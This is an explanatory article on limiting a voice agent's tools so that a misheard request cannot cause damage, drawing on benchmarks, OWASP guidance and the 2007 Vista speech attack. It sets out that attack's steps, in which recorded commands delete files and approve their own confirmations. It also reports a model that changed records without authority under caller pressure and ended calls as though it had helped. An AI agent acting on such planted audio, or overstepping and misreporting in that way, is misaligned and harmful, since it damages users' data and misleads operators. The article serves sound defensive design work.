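# Limiting a voice agent's tools so that a misheard request cannot run arbitrary commands

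## How a spoken request becomes an action

A voice agent interprets spoken requests with a language model and carries out actions, such as starting a timer, booking a table or sending a message. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program turns part of that text into actions by running functions, called tools, that a developer has supplied. Voice agents mishear people, and the developer's choice of tools determines how much harm a misheard request can do. An agent that can only set timers will at worst set a wrong timer, but if it also has a shell, a program that runs any command it receives as text, the same kind of mistake can delete a folder of photographs.

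### From microphone to effect

Take one request, "Set a timer for fifteen minutes", spoken to a device on a kitchen shelf.

A small detector on the device listens all the time for a wake word, the fixed name or phrase that opens a request. It scores how closely the latest audio matches that phrase, and when the score exceeds a threshold, the device starts passing audio on. Lowering the threshold means the owner has to repeat the phrase less often, but it also makes the television more likely to wake the device.

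Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the audio into text. A recogniser usually produces several candidate transcripts, with "fifteen" perhaps just ahead of "fifty", but often it passes on only the most likely one, so the later stages have no record of the uncertainty. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes earlier dialogue systems that carried the competing transcripts into the later stages. Alongside the recogniser, an endpointer decides when the speaker has finished, either from silence or, in some newer systems, from whether the words so far make a complete request.

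The language model receives the transcript together with descriptions of the available tools. It replies with a tool call, which is a tool name with argument values, in this case `set_timer(minutes=15)`. The call is only text until the host program executes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model emits a structured call, the host program executes it, and the result may influence what the model does next. One spoken sentence can therefore set off several calls. LiveKit's *Tool loop design*, a guide for developers who build voice agents on its framework, gives a default limit of three consecutive tool calls per turn, after which the model has to answer in words with its tools switched off.

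Before executing a call, the program can check that a tool with that name exists, that the arguments have the right types and permitted values, and that the user is allowed to take the action. Surapani and colleagues want permission checked at every call, rather than only once at the start through a broad credential, because the person who asked, the model that chose the action and the program that holds the passwords are separate parties. A valid password therefore shows very little about whether anyone asked for this particular action.

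If the call passes, the program runs the tool and the timer starts. A well-designed system then checks the result and reports it in words, such as "Fifty minutes, starting now," so that the cook can object if the duration is wrong. A chime alone would not tell the cook what duration was set.

The most important step is what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the point at which the rest of the system starts to depend on a provisional hearing as a stored fact, a plan or a request that the program may execute. They separate this from the end of speech. An endpointer detects whether the person seems to have stopped talking, not whether the system has enough evidence to act. The difference matters in systems that begin work on a half-finished sentence to reply faster. If someone says "Text Anna, no, Hannah", the message to Anna may be ready to go before the correction arrives. LiveKit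 advises developers to block interruptions while a tool writes data, because a booking or a card payment that stops halfway causes problems. This is sensible, but it also means that a shout of "no, stop" will not halt the tool once it has begun.

Engineers call the arrangement above a cascade, but some voice agents instead use a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly, without a separate transcription step. Such a model can use tone, hesitation and overlapping voices, which a plain transcript leaves out, and it avoids some of the delay that builds up from stage to stage. However, according to Xu and colleagues, its internal decisions are harder to see, especially when the same model also does the planning and calls the tools. When a cascade sets the wrong timer, a developer can open the log and find "fifty" in the transcript, whereas a speech-to-speech model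 may leave only a recording and the wrong timer. Some designs fall in between. Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at once with a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds, also produces an internal stream of text, which gives developers some visibility but not a full record of how it reached an action.

Tools can be limited in the same way in both designs. To set a timer, a speech-to-speech model must still send the program a structured call, which the program can check just as it would in the other design. Some voice models instead hand the request to a second, more general agent, in which case the second agent's tools need the check. The limit does not depend on how the system heard the request, or on whether anyone can reconstruct what it heard.

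### Ways of mishearing

A misheard request here means any speech that the system acts on in a way the speaker did not intend, even if it transcribed the words correctly.

| Kind | What happens in the room | What the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| False wake | A film character says something close to the wake word, then "Call my lawyer" | "Call my lawyer" |
| Substituted word | "Clear the temp folder" | "Clear the team folder" |
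| Lost negation | "Don't unlock the back door" | "Unlock the back door" |
| Turn cut off early | "Delete the photos", a pause, "that came out blurry" | "Delete the photos" |
| Overheard talk | After a real request, the owner turns to a guest: "We should order another case of wine" | An order for a case of wine |

Only the substituted word and the lost negation are transcription errors. In the other rows, every word the agent received may be correct. A perfect recogniser would still send the film character's line to the language model, and would pass on "Delete the photos" if the endpointer closed the turn during the pause. The usual measure of recognition quality, word error rate (WER), is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. It does not capture the failures in those other rows well. It also counts every wrong word equally, although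 a wrong number is much more likely than a wrong "the" to change a tool call.

Engineers have separate remedies for some of these cases. Xu and colleagues treat "device-directedness", whether someone was talking to the assistant at all, as a separate problem from deciding when a turn has ended. They also describe detectors that distinguish a pause from the end of a turn, and others that stop the system from treating leftover sound from its own loudspeaker as an interruption. Each of these reduces one kind of mistake without eliminating it, and a household device picks up so much speech in a year that some mistakes are still likely.

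The language model may catch some errors, such as "minuets" for "minutes" in "Set a timer for fifteen minuets." The dangerous mishearings in the table are harder to catch because they are all sensible sentences. People do ask to unlock doors and delete photos, and a model that questioned every such request would annoy them.

### Tools, schemas and the shell

Each tool comes with a schema, the declared list of its arguments with their types and permitted values. Here are two tools written in the same form:

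```
set_timer(minutes: whole number from 1 to 180)
run_shell(command: text)
```

`set_timer` and `run_shell` each take one argument, but `set_timer` accepts only 180 values, so a developer could list and review every possible call. `run_shell` accepts any text. The 95 printable characters on an ordinary keyboard can form about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different 20-character strings. The shell would reject most of these as gibberish, but valid commands can erase a disk, upload a folder to a stranger or install new software. Limiting the length would help little, because a short command can download and run a longer program.

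A misheard value has very different consequences for a timer tool and for a shell. If "fifteen" becomes "fifty", `set_timer(minutes=50)` is a valid call and the timer goes off 35 minutes late. If "fifteen" becomes "fifteen hundred", the value is out of range and the program refuses the call. The shell has no such limit. Suppose the recogniser turns "Clear the temp folder" into "Clear the team folder". The recogniser's output doesn't have to look like a command, because the language model will write a working command to clear the team folder. The shell will run it with all the rights of its user account. This is arbitrary command execution, the ability to make a computer run any command, not only those that someone chose in advance. An agent whose only tool is a `clear_temp()` that takes no arguments can't clear the team folder. It might refuse, ask, or clear the temporary folder anyway, which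 is what the speaker wanted.

The relevant quantity is the agent's tool surface, meaning everything the program will run for the agent, counting both the tools and the argument values they accept. The number of tools is a poor guide to the size of this surface, since an agent with forty narrow tools can have a far smaller one than an agent with a single shell. Tool names are also a poor guide. If a function called `set_timer` takes its minutes as free text and pastes them into a shell command, it can run arbitrary commands, because the text can include a second command after the number.

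A limit on a tool's arguments can be enforced in code or only described to the model. LiveKit's guide shows both in a restaurant tool whose party size should be between 1 and 12. In the Node.js version, the schema sets the minimum and maximum, so the program can reject a party of 60. In the Python version, the type is any whole number, and the range appears only in the description given to the model. A model that follows descriptions well will seldom enter 60, but nothing in that version of the tool stops the call if it does. LiveKit recommends stating the permitted values in the description even where the type can enforce them, on the grounds that the model gives more weight to the description than to the schema. This helps reduce bad calls, but the tool still needs a check that rejects them.

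The same guide's confirmation step has a similar weakness. Its booking tool takes an argument called `read_back`, which the model should set to true only after it has read the details aloud and the user has agreed. If the value is false, the tool does not make the booking. LiveKit presents this as preventing a reservation before the user has confirmed, but the model sets the value itself, and the program has no independent evidence that the user agreed. If the model mistakes a "yes" from a guest at the next table for the caller's, `read_back` will be true and the booking will go through. A confirmation that the program collects directly, such as a button press, does not have this weakness.

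### Expected harm

A short formula keeps these points apart. Let $u$ be what people near the microphone actually said, $A$ the set of actions that the program will run for the agent, $P(a \mid u)$ the probability that the agent ends up taking action $a$ given that speech, and $H(a)$ the harm that $a$ would do in that situation. Then

$$E[H \mid u] = \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid u)\, H(a).$$

The expected harm is the sum, over every action the program will run, of the action's probability times its harm. An action here means a tool together with its argument values, so `set_timer(15)` and `set_timer(50)` are different actions. If one request sets off a chain of calls, the whole chain counts as one action, because calls that are harmless alone can do harm together.

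In a cascade the probability has two parts. If $t$ stands for a possible transcript, then

$$P(a \mid u) = \sum_t P(t \mid u)\, P(a \mid t),$$

where the first factor belongs to the microphone, the endpointer and the recogniser, and the second to the language model. Better recognition improves the first and a better model improves the second. Restricting the tools touches neither. It removes members of $A$, and an action that the program will not run contributes a term of zero, whatever the recogniser heard and whatever the model asked for.

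As an invented example, suppose a voice agent sets the wrong timer in 4 requests out of 100, and each mistake does one unit of harm. The expected harm from wrong timers is then 0.04 units per request. Suppose the agent also has a shell, and in one request out of 100,000 it composes a command that destroys something irreplaceable, doing 100,000 units of harm. This adds 1 unit per request, for a total of 1.04, nearly all of it from an event that most owners would never see. Halving both error rates would reduce the total to 0.52, while removing the shell would reduce it to 0.04.

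This conclusion depends on the guesses. If the ruinous command occurs once in a billion requests instead, its term is 0.0001, and fixing the timers matters more. Nobody can list all the terms for a shell, let alone estimate them, but a developer can check all 180 values for `set_timer` and find the worst one. Expected harm can never exceed the harm of the worst action in $A$, so this check gives an upper bound that holds even if the recogniser is very inaccurate.

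Removing an action does not make the remaining actions more likely to be the right ones. The cook who said "fifteen" and was heard as saying "fifty" gets a fifty-minute timer from either agent. Where the agent would have taken the removed action, it ideally refuses or asks a question. But a model with few tools may instead call the one that fits best, which gives that action's harm more weight in the sum. This hardly matters if the tool sets a timer, but it does matter if the tool unlocks a door.

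Other safeguards affect other parts of the same sum. Confirmation, when it works, lowers the probability of the actions it covers. A sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the files, devices and networks a program can reach, makes some actions impossible and others less harmful. The formula leaves out the value of what a restricted agent can no longer do for its owner, which is the main argument against restricting its tools.

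### Least privilege and excessive agency

The idea of limiting a program's rights in case it goes wrong is much older than language models. Its standard statement comes from a 1975 tutorial by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under "least privilege", one of eight design principles reproduced in Levchenko's course material on computer security (*CSE 127*, 2017), they say that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". That reason fits a misheard request well, although security writing tends to invoke the principle against attackers.

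Two of their other principles also apply to voice agents. Complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, and the check on each tool call is a modern example. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse everything except what someone has expressly permitted, as an allowlist does. They argue that if a designer leaves an item off a list of permissions, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions allows something the system should refuse and may go unnoticed in normal use. A developer who gives an agent a shell and then tries to filter out dangerous commands is relying on a list of prohibitions.

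The closest current guidance for systems built on language models comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose volunteers publish ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" of a model, regardless of what made the model malfunction. The common triggers it lists are information the model makes up and prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the planter's instructions. It does not list mishearing, which fits the definition a little awkwardly because a model that correctly follows a wrong transcript has not malfunctioned. The remedies still apply because they constrain what happens after the model produces its output.

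OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A voice assistant built to read out calendar entries would have all three if its calendar tool could also delete entries, if it logged in with an account that could open everyone's calendar, and if it deleted entries without asking. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions (its word for tools) "where possible", such as those that run a shell command or fetch a web address. For example, an application that needs to write output to a file could do so through a shell, but a tool that only writes files is safer because the shell could also run any other command. OWASP also lists as a fault an extension that is meant to run one specific shell command but fails to block others. Google's Android Developers guidance for phone apps, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, similarly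 recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over a tool that can execute any shell command.

The newer edition of the OWASP list (2026) ranks excessive agency third among the risks to applications built on language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it rose from sixth, and that this was the change on which experts' votes and incident data agreed most clearly. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases and carried a quarter of the weight in the ranking. These databases collect security flaws, so the ranking is poor evidence about how often a kitchen device acts on a misheard word. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's comparison of the two editions, the recommended mitigations changed little and still include avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell.

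The words "where possible" in the 2025 text matter because least privilege depends on the agent's job. An agent that only sets timers and turns on lamps doesn't need a shell, so least privilege rules one out. If the agent is meant to do whatever its owner might do at a keyboard, the principle doesn't settle whether to include a shell. The developer then has to rely on OWASP's other recommendations to narrow the permissions of the account behind the tool and require human approval before high-impact actions. OWASP separately recommends logs and limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time, as measures that reduce the damage without preventing it.

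## What one wrong word does to a tool call

Two transcripts with the same word error rate (WER) can lead to very different tool calls. If the recogniser gets one of the five words in "Set the temperature to 22" wrong, the WER is 20%. Writing "a" for "the" still sets the thermostat to 22, but writing "32" for "22" sets it to 32. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) uses this pair of errors to introduce SpeechEvalX, an experiment that measures how often each kind of wrong word makes a tool call wrong.

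### Seven kinds of wrong word

Wang and colleagues collected 594 spoken requests, half from each of two existing benchmarks. Of these, 540 should lead to a single tool call and 54 to none. Three recognisers transcribed the audio, and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, either generated a call from each transcript or made none. A call counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments matched the reference answer.

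The model was right 82.3% of the time with a perfect transcript, 74.9% with transcripts from Whisper large-v3, 73.2% with SenseVoice-Small and 71.9% with Paraformer. These three speech recognisers had word error rates of 6.3% to 8.1%, and their errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 to 10.4 percentage points. Even a flawless recogniser would have left most of the failures, because the model got 17.7% of the requests wrong with a perfect transcript.

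A real transcript may contain several errors, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the call. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced errors of their own. For 210 of the requests they produced seven altered transcripts, each with a single edit to a different kind of word. They then counted the calls that went from right to wrong ($H$) and the few that went from wrong to right ($R$). The net loss is

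$$L = \frac{H - R}{210},$$

which for numbers is (51 − 5)/210, or 21.9 percentage points.

| Word changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss, Qwen2.5-7B (points) | Net loss, Llama-3.1-8B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number, time or date | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Word that selects the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
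| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Other word with no role in the call | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The order of the kinds of error is the same for both language models. The 95% confidence intervals for negation (20.0 to 31.9) and number (16.7 to 27.6) overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which is worse. Both intervals are well above the one for function words (0.5 to 5.7).

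The experiment fixed how often each error occurred, whereas real recognisers get names wrong far more often than they drop a "not". Among the three recognisers' transcripts, 42 contained a negation error, and the call failed for 20 of those. Name errors appeared in 128 transcripts, with 37 failures, and number errors in 104, with 35. Calls failed at a higher rate when the transcript had a negation error, but name and number errors each appeared in more failed calls. These counts don't show which error caused a failure, because a transcript with a wrong name may contain other wrong words too.

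Wang and colleagues also tested whether the kind of word helps predict which calls will fail. They scored each prediction method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed call as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is guessing. Basic facts such as the size and type of the edit gave 0.62. Adding two measures of changed meaning, and whether the edit touched a word that mattered to the call, raised the score to 0.73, and the kind of word raised it further to 0.78. The method needs the correct transcript, so it can help a developer choose test cases but can't detect errors in a running agent, such as a "32" that should have been "22".

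### Which safeguards could stop the bad calls

Across all seven kinds of edit, 216 calls went from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted these calls by the fault in the final output but did not test any safeguards, so the right-hand column below and the conclusions drawn from it are inferences from their categories.

| Fault in the output | Calls | Share | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
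| Wrong value in the right tool | 103 | 47.7% | A tight limit on values, or a confirmation |
| Missing or invalid argument structure | 48 | 22.2% | A schema check, in some cases |
| Wrong tool | 42 | 19.4% | Removing that tool, if the agent can do without it |
| Wrong decision on whether to call | 17 | 7.9% | Removing the tool, if the call was unwanted |
| Malformed output | 6 | 2.8% | A schema check, in some cases |

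Removing tools can help with at most 27% of the bad calls, those with a wrong tool or a wrong decision. The true share is probably lower, because a developer can only remove tools the agent doesn't need, and some confusions will be between two tools it does need, such as one that pauses an alarm and one that deletes it. A wrong decision may also mean the model failed to make a call the speaker wanted, which a shorter list of tools won't fix.

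Structural faults and malformed outputs make up another 25%, and schema checks can catch some of them. A program can detect that a required argument is missing, or that a date appears where the schema requires a number. Home Assistant, a working voice agent limited to home-control commands, uses such checks. When a check refuses a call, the speaker still doesn't get what they asked for, but nothing changes and the agent can ask again.

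The other 48% are harder to stop. In these 103 calls, the model chose the right tool and filled in the right arguments but got a value wrong, so the call can pass every check on its form. A limit on values works only if it is tight. A thermostat tool that accepts 16 to 26 degrees would refuse 32, but it would accept 25 from someone who said 21. An allowlist of contacts would block a message to a stranger, but not a message to Hannah that was meant for Anna. Confirmation can catch both errors if the user listens to the question and the agent hears the answer correctly. In 2018, an Amazon Echo sent a private recording despite its small command set and a spoken confirmation.

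The percentages count wrong calls and ignore how much harm each one does, so they don't show that restricting tools solves only a quarter of the problem. They would also look very different for an agent whose only tool is a shell, where the "value" is the entire command. That agent could never pick the wrong tool and would rarely fail a schema check. The same misunderstandings would still happen, but nearly all of them would produce wrong values in valid calls, which the program is least likely to catch.

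The exact shares deserve some caution because they reflect an artificial mix with equal numbers of each kind of wrong word. Both language models are small and date from 2024, and a larger current model might repair more errors from context. The speech was synthetic and in English. Each request needed at most one call, so the experiment can't show how a wrong value spreads through a chain of calls. Wang and colleagues scored the calls but did not measure their effects on a real system or test an agent with a shell.

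### Newer models and the same weak point

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models that take in audio directly. They turned 313 written customer requests into speech with six synthetic voices, then looked at the cases where a model made the right call from the text but a wrong one from the audio. Wrong values were again the largest group of these failures, at 57.2% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni.

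Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 5.5% to 15.5% of failures. Most of the rest were wrong decisions about whether to use a tool. Every request in this test required a call, so in these cases the model presumably failed to make one, and removing tools would not have helped. On this evidence, a shorter tool list could prevent a smaller share of errors than SpeechEvalX suggests. Speech also lowered overall accuracy by less than in SpeechEvalX, 1.8 to 4.8 points, although the two experiments scored answers differently.

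Tests on recordings of real people show a similar gap between choosing the right tool and getting its arguments right. On Full-Duplex-Bench v3, which uses natural, hesitant speech, GPT-Realtime scores 0.876 for tool choice and 0.680 for argument accuracy, according to the results page *FDB v3 demo*.

A language model can send wrong arguments even when the recogniser makes no mistake. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as the middle stage of a cascade, giving them the caller's words as text in 490 simulated phone calls. A mock company system responded to the arguments each model sent, so a wrong tracking number produced an error. Six of the seven models scored similarly for choosing the right tool, earning between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points. Their scores varied more widely for argument values, from 64.9% to 78.1%, and for reaching the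 result the caller had asked for, from 42.4% to 73.3%.

The overall scores of those six models spanned 24.4 points, but bad tool calls explain only part of that. Half of the overall score is for the conversation, including whether the agent goes silent while a tool runs and whether it replies in a script that the speech software can read aloud. On the task half alone, the models' scores spanned 11.2 points. Language models judged part of the task score and all of the conversation score, and Mishra and colleagues have not yet checked those judgments against blinded human ratings. Only 32 to 40 of the scored calls in each run tested how a model handled garbled or split speech, which is too few to show how well it copes with mishearing. The experiment does show that a developer who tests only whether the agent picks the right tool will miss much of what goes wrong.

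### Whole conversations

During a customer-service call, a voice agent has many chances to mishear and some chances to recover. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. A simulated customer spoke to the agent, and a task counted as complete only if the company's database ended in the right state and the customer had received the necessary information. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

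Two reviewers identified the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls, and attributed it to the agent in 77 calls and to the simulated customer in the rest. Of the agent's 77 errors, 29 were faulty reasoning and 26 were transcription errors. Many calls got stuck on authentication because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out. This is frustrating for the customer but fairly safe, since a wrong email address usually matches no account and the system refuses to go further. A misheard temperature or first name in a contact list is riskier because it is more likely to match a valid entry.

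These scores soon went out of date. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later post from the company that built the test, gives 67% for an xAI model released in April 2026, 29 points above the best result in the March paper. Sierra attributes the jump to explicit reasoning, which earlier voice models lacked. The model still failed one task in three. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that GPT-Live-1, its new voice model, ranked first when paired with GPT-6 Astra on Tau3, the wider suite that now includes the spoken tasks. Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, now uses a revised test, τ-Voice 2.0. GPT-Live-1 ran there with extra instructions that the other models did not receive, so its score is not strictly comparable with theirs.

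In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni the same customer-service tasks by speech and by text. They found a wrong name, digit or identifier in 32% of the spoken runs and 2% of the written ones. The wrong value typically made the tool call fail, and the model then often repeated the identical call until it ran out of steps. Such repetition occurred in 29% of spoken runs and 18% of written ones.

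Fan and colleagues then trained the model with a small reward for each tool call that succeeded and a small penalty for each that failed. On τ-Voice, the model's success rate rose from 24% to 53%, and the share of mishearings it recovered from rose from 42% to 62%. It also learned to ask callers to spell their names, although the reward included nothing specific to spelling. The method depends on wrong values producing errors, so if a thermostat accepts a misheard setting of 32 degrees, the model gets no sign of the mistake.

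### Spoken instructions at the command line

The tests above gave agents a fixed set of tools for each job. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to shell access by passing spoken instructions to agents that work at a command line or on a desktop. Such instructions are full of filenames and paths, where getting one letter wrong can identify a different file.

On 60 command-line tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna scored 40.75% from the original written instructions. Its score fell by about two fifths, to 24.20%, when Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, transcribed a synthetic reading of them, but was 40.84% when Gemini, a general model that accepts audio, transcribed it. The loss was smaller with human recordings of 351 desktop tasks, where a Gemini-based agent scored 61.76% from text and between 55% and 59% from speech.

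Word error rate correlated only weakly with the agent's score, at 0.220 across 500 combinations of task and interface. Chiba and colleagues obtained 0.466 with a measure that checks which of the user's requirements the transcript preserved and weights them by how the task is graded. This fits the SpeechEvalX finding that the effect of an error depends on which word is wrong.

However, the scores measure only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that stopped because it could not find a misheard filename and an agent that overwrote the wrong file might both score zero. Talk2Agent therefore shows that mishearing can make a command-line agent fail much more often, but not how often it makes the agent do damage.

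### When the right action is none

Some speech should not trigger a tool call, even when the system hears it accurately. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* with VG-Bench, a set of 1,018 items for a wearable assistant. In 400 of them, the same command for a consequential tool comes once from the wearer and once from a bystander farther away. The agent should obey the wearer and stay silent when the bystander speaks.

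None of the six audio models that Zhang and colleagues tested could reliably ignore a bystander's commands. The best at this, Kimi-Audio, stayed silent for 14% of them and chose the right tool for only 53% of the wearer's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the wearer's commands but stayed silent for just 1% of the bystander's, so it responded to commands almost regardless of who gave them.

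Training Qwen3-Omni on examples of this kind helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' trained model stayed silent for 73 of 80 bystander commands that were not in its training data, and still chose the right tool for every command from the nearby wearer. But part of this gain came from bystanders sounding farther away. When the bystander's voice sounded as close as the wearer's, the model stayed silent for only 35% to 50% of the commands. It also remained poor at ignoring people thinking aloud, staying silent for 52% of those recordings, compared with 50% before training. The bystanders' voices were synthetic and the figures come from a single training run, so performance in a real room could differ considerably.

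Other tests show the same bias towards acting. Laskar and colleagues gave models some requests that needed a tool and some that did not. Qwen3-Omni correctly used a tool in 92.7% of the cases that needed one, but correctly refrained in only 43.9% of the others. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was more balanced, at 85.2% and 73.1%. In τ-Voice, OpenAI's agent ignored just 6% of the coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people that it should have ignored, while the agents from Google and xAI ignored a little over half. Many of these errors were only a needless reply or pause, so the τ-Voice figures overstate how often an agent would have run a tool.

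A caller can also push an agent into an action that company rules forbid. Fan and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes gave in to an insistent caller, changed a record without authority and ended the call as though it had helped. It made wrong changes in 23% of the τ-Voice tasks before training and 10% after. If a rule in the program blocked unauthorised changes, preventing them would not depend on how the model responds to pressure.

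Most published tests could not detect this kind of unwanted action. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked the state of an outside system or a record of the actions taken. They point out that a silent agent may still have started a background task.

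## Windows Vista, 2007: speech control of a whole desktop

Microsoft put Windows Vista on general sale on 30 January 2007, with speech recognition that could operate almost everything on the desktop. By the end of that day, a blogger had shown that a recording played through the computer's own speakers could delete the user's documents. Vista matched speech directly to commands and had no language model, so it was not a voice agent in the sense used here. It is still a fairly clean test of limits on actions, because no part of the system could check whether a command made sense.

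### What speech could operate

Vista treated speech either as a command, which made the computer do something, or as dictation, which put text into a document. The speaker didn't have to say beforehand which one was intended. Microsoft's *Commanding and dictation one mode or two in Windows Vista*, a developer's blog post, gives examples of both. Saying "File" opened the File menu, and saying "Open" then brought up the window for choosing a file. When the text editor Notepad was open, an ordinary sentence appeared in it as text.

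*Windows Vista Speech Recognition Step-by-Step Guide* (Phillips, 2007) lists commands for starting programs, switching between them, and selecting menus and buttons. According to Microsoft's *Windows Speech Recognition general commands*, a user could launch any application on the computer by saying "Open" or "Start" followed by its name. The recogniser built part of its command list from the labels on the screen, so each new window made new phrases valid. At any moment the list resembled an allowlist, but a speaker could change it by opening another window, and in a few steps could do most of what was possible with a mouse.

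This breadth was deliberate. Phillips names people with repetitive stress injuries and mobility impairments among the intended users. Someone who can't hold a mouse still needs to delete files, so removing that command would have defeated part of the feature's purpose.

Speech recognition was off until the user set it up. After that, it loaded with Windows and could wait in a sleep mode, where it responded to "Start listening", a phrase that was the same on every computer.

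### A recording that gave commands

On the morning of the launch, Sebastian Krahmer of the security team at the software company SuSE asked on Dailydave, a mailing list for security researchers, what would happen if a website played a sound file containing spoken commands. The microphone would pick up the sound from the speakers, and the recogniser might mistake it for the user's voice.

George Ou (2007), a technology blogger, replied that an operating system ought to distinguish its own sounds from others. The usual method is echo cancellation, which subtracts the sound a computer is playing from the sound its microphone picks up. Microsoft's own chat program, Windows Messenger, already did this, but Vista's speech recognition did not. In an account on the site of the hacker group THC (2007), Krahmer wrote that the fix might be harder in Vista. A chat program plays the sound it has to cancel,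 he explained, but here the sound came from a web browser, so Windows would have to cancel it at a lower level, for all programs at once.

Ou then tested the idea. That evening Ou described a sequence that had worked:

1. "Start listening" woke the recogniser.
2. "Start" and "Windows Explorer" opened the file browser.
3. A few more phrases, including a number and "OK", selected the documents folder.
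4. "Delete" and "yes" moved it to the recycle bin.
5. "Show desktop", "recycle bin", "empty" and "yes" erased it.

Windows prompted for confirmation twice and accepted the recorded "yes" both times. This is a more extreme form of the weakness in LiveKit's `read_back` argument, because Vista accepted approval through the same channel as the request, whatever the source of the sound.

The recording didn't have to be especially loud. It also worked with voices the recogniser had not learned, although Ou found that recognition was less accurate with them. Ou did not put the file on a website that would play it automatically, but considered that step trivial. Rich Mogull (2007), another member of the list, got a simpler recording to work the same day, on a Mac running Vista in a virtual machine with terrible sound quality.

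### Two limits, and what lay outside them

Some commands failed. When Mogull tried to create a user account by voice, Windows showed a User Account Control (UAC) prompt that did not respond to speech. UAC, which was new in Vista, ran programs with ordinary rights, even for an administrator, until the user approved a request for more rights on a screen that dimmed everything else. By default, speech could not operate that screen. Because the user had to approve the request by mouse or keyboard, this confirmation was much stronger than the "yes" in the deletion test.

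In the other failure, which did not involve administrator rights, Ou could open the command prompt, Vista's shell, by voice but could not get it to run commands. Ou gave no reason, but dictation is the likely one, because a command has to be entered as free text. Microsoft's *Where does dictation work in Windows Speech Recognition?* explains that dictation worked properly only in programs that supported a particular text-input technology or used standard text boxes. Word and Notepad qualified, but Excel and PowerPoint did not, and the command prompt probably didn't either. If so, a compatibility gap kept speech out of the shell, and Microsoft might have closed it in the next version as an improvement.

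| Attempt by recorded voice | UAC | Limit on dictation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a user account | Blocked it | Not relevant | Failed |
| Run a command at the command prompt | Not reached | Probably blocked it | The window opened but ran nothing |
| Delete the documents folder and empty the bin | No prompt | Not relevant | Worked |
| Download a program and run it with the user's rights | No prompt | Did not prevent it | Worked |

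Neither limit protected the user's own files. UAC protects the operating system and other people's accounts from programs that request more than ordinary rights. Deleting one's own documents took only ordinary rights, so Windows did not show the prompt. It also took no dictation, since the user could complete every step by naming a button or something else on the screen. The files a home user would miss most, such as photographs and letters, therefore had less protection than Windows, which the user could reinstall from a disc.

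The list took a few days to settle the last row of the table. Ou first suggested that speech could direct the browser to a program and run it, then decided on 31 January that UAC would stop any such program. By 1 February Ou had changed position again, reporting in a message that Krahmer (2007) quoted that Mogull had run a program this way, and that UAC would not appear as long as the program kept to the user's own rights. Such a program can do whatever its author wrote it to do within those rights, so speech could in effect execute arbitrary commands through the browser, even though it could not use the shell. A developer who had checked only whether speech could type into the command prompt would have wrongly concluded that Vista was safe from arbitrary command execution.

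### Right words from the wrong source

The recording contained the word "delete", the recogniser transcribed it correctly, and Windows deleted the folder. A perfect recogniser would have made the attack more reliable. Because the attack involved no transcription error, it belongs with the false wake and overheard talk described earlier.

Vista's recogniser could also get words wrong. In July 2006, at a demonstration for financial analysts, a pre-release version turned "I hope you like the DVD" into "I hope you let the DVD" and got few of the presenter's other words right. The next day, a member of the speech team wrote on a Microsoft (2006) blog that the cause was probably a fault in the audio level.

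The UAC prompt appeared when an action needed administrator rights, whether the action began with the user, a website or a misheard word. It therefore set the same limit on the damage that a misheard sentence or a stranger's recording could do through speech.

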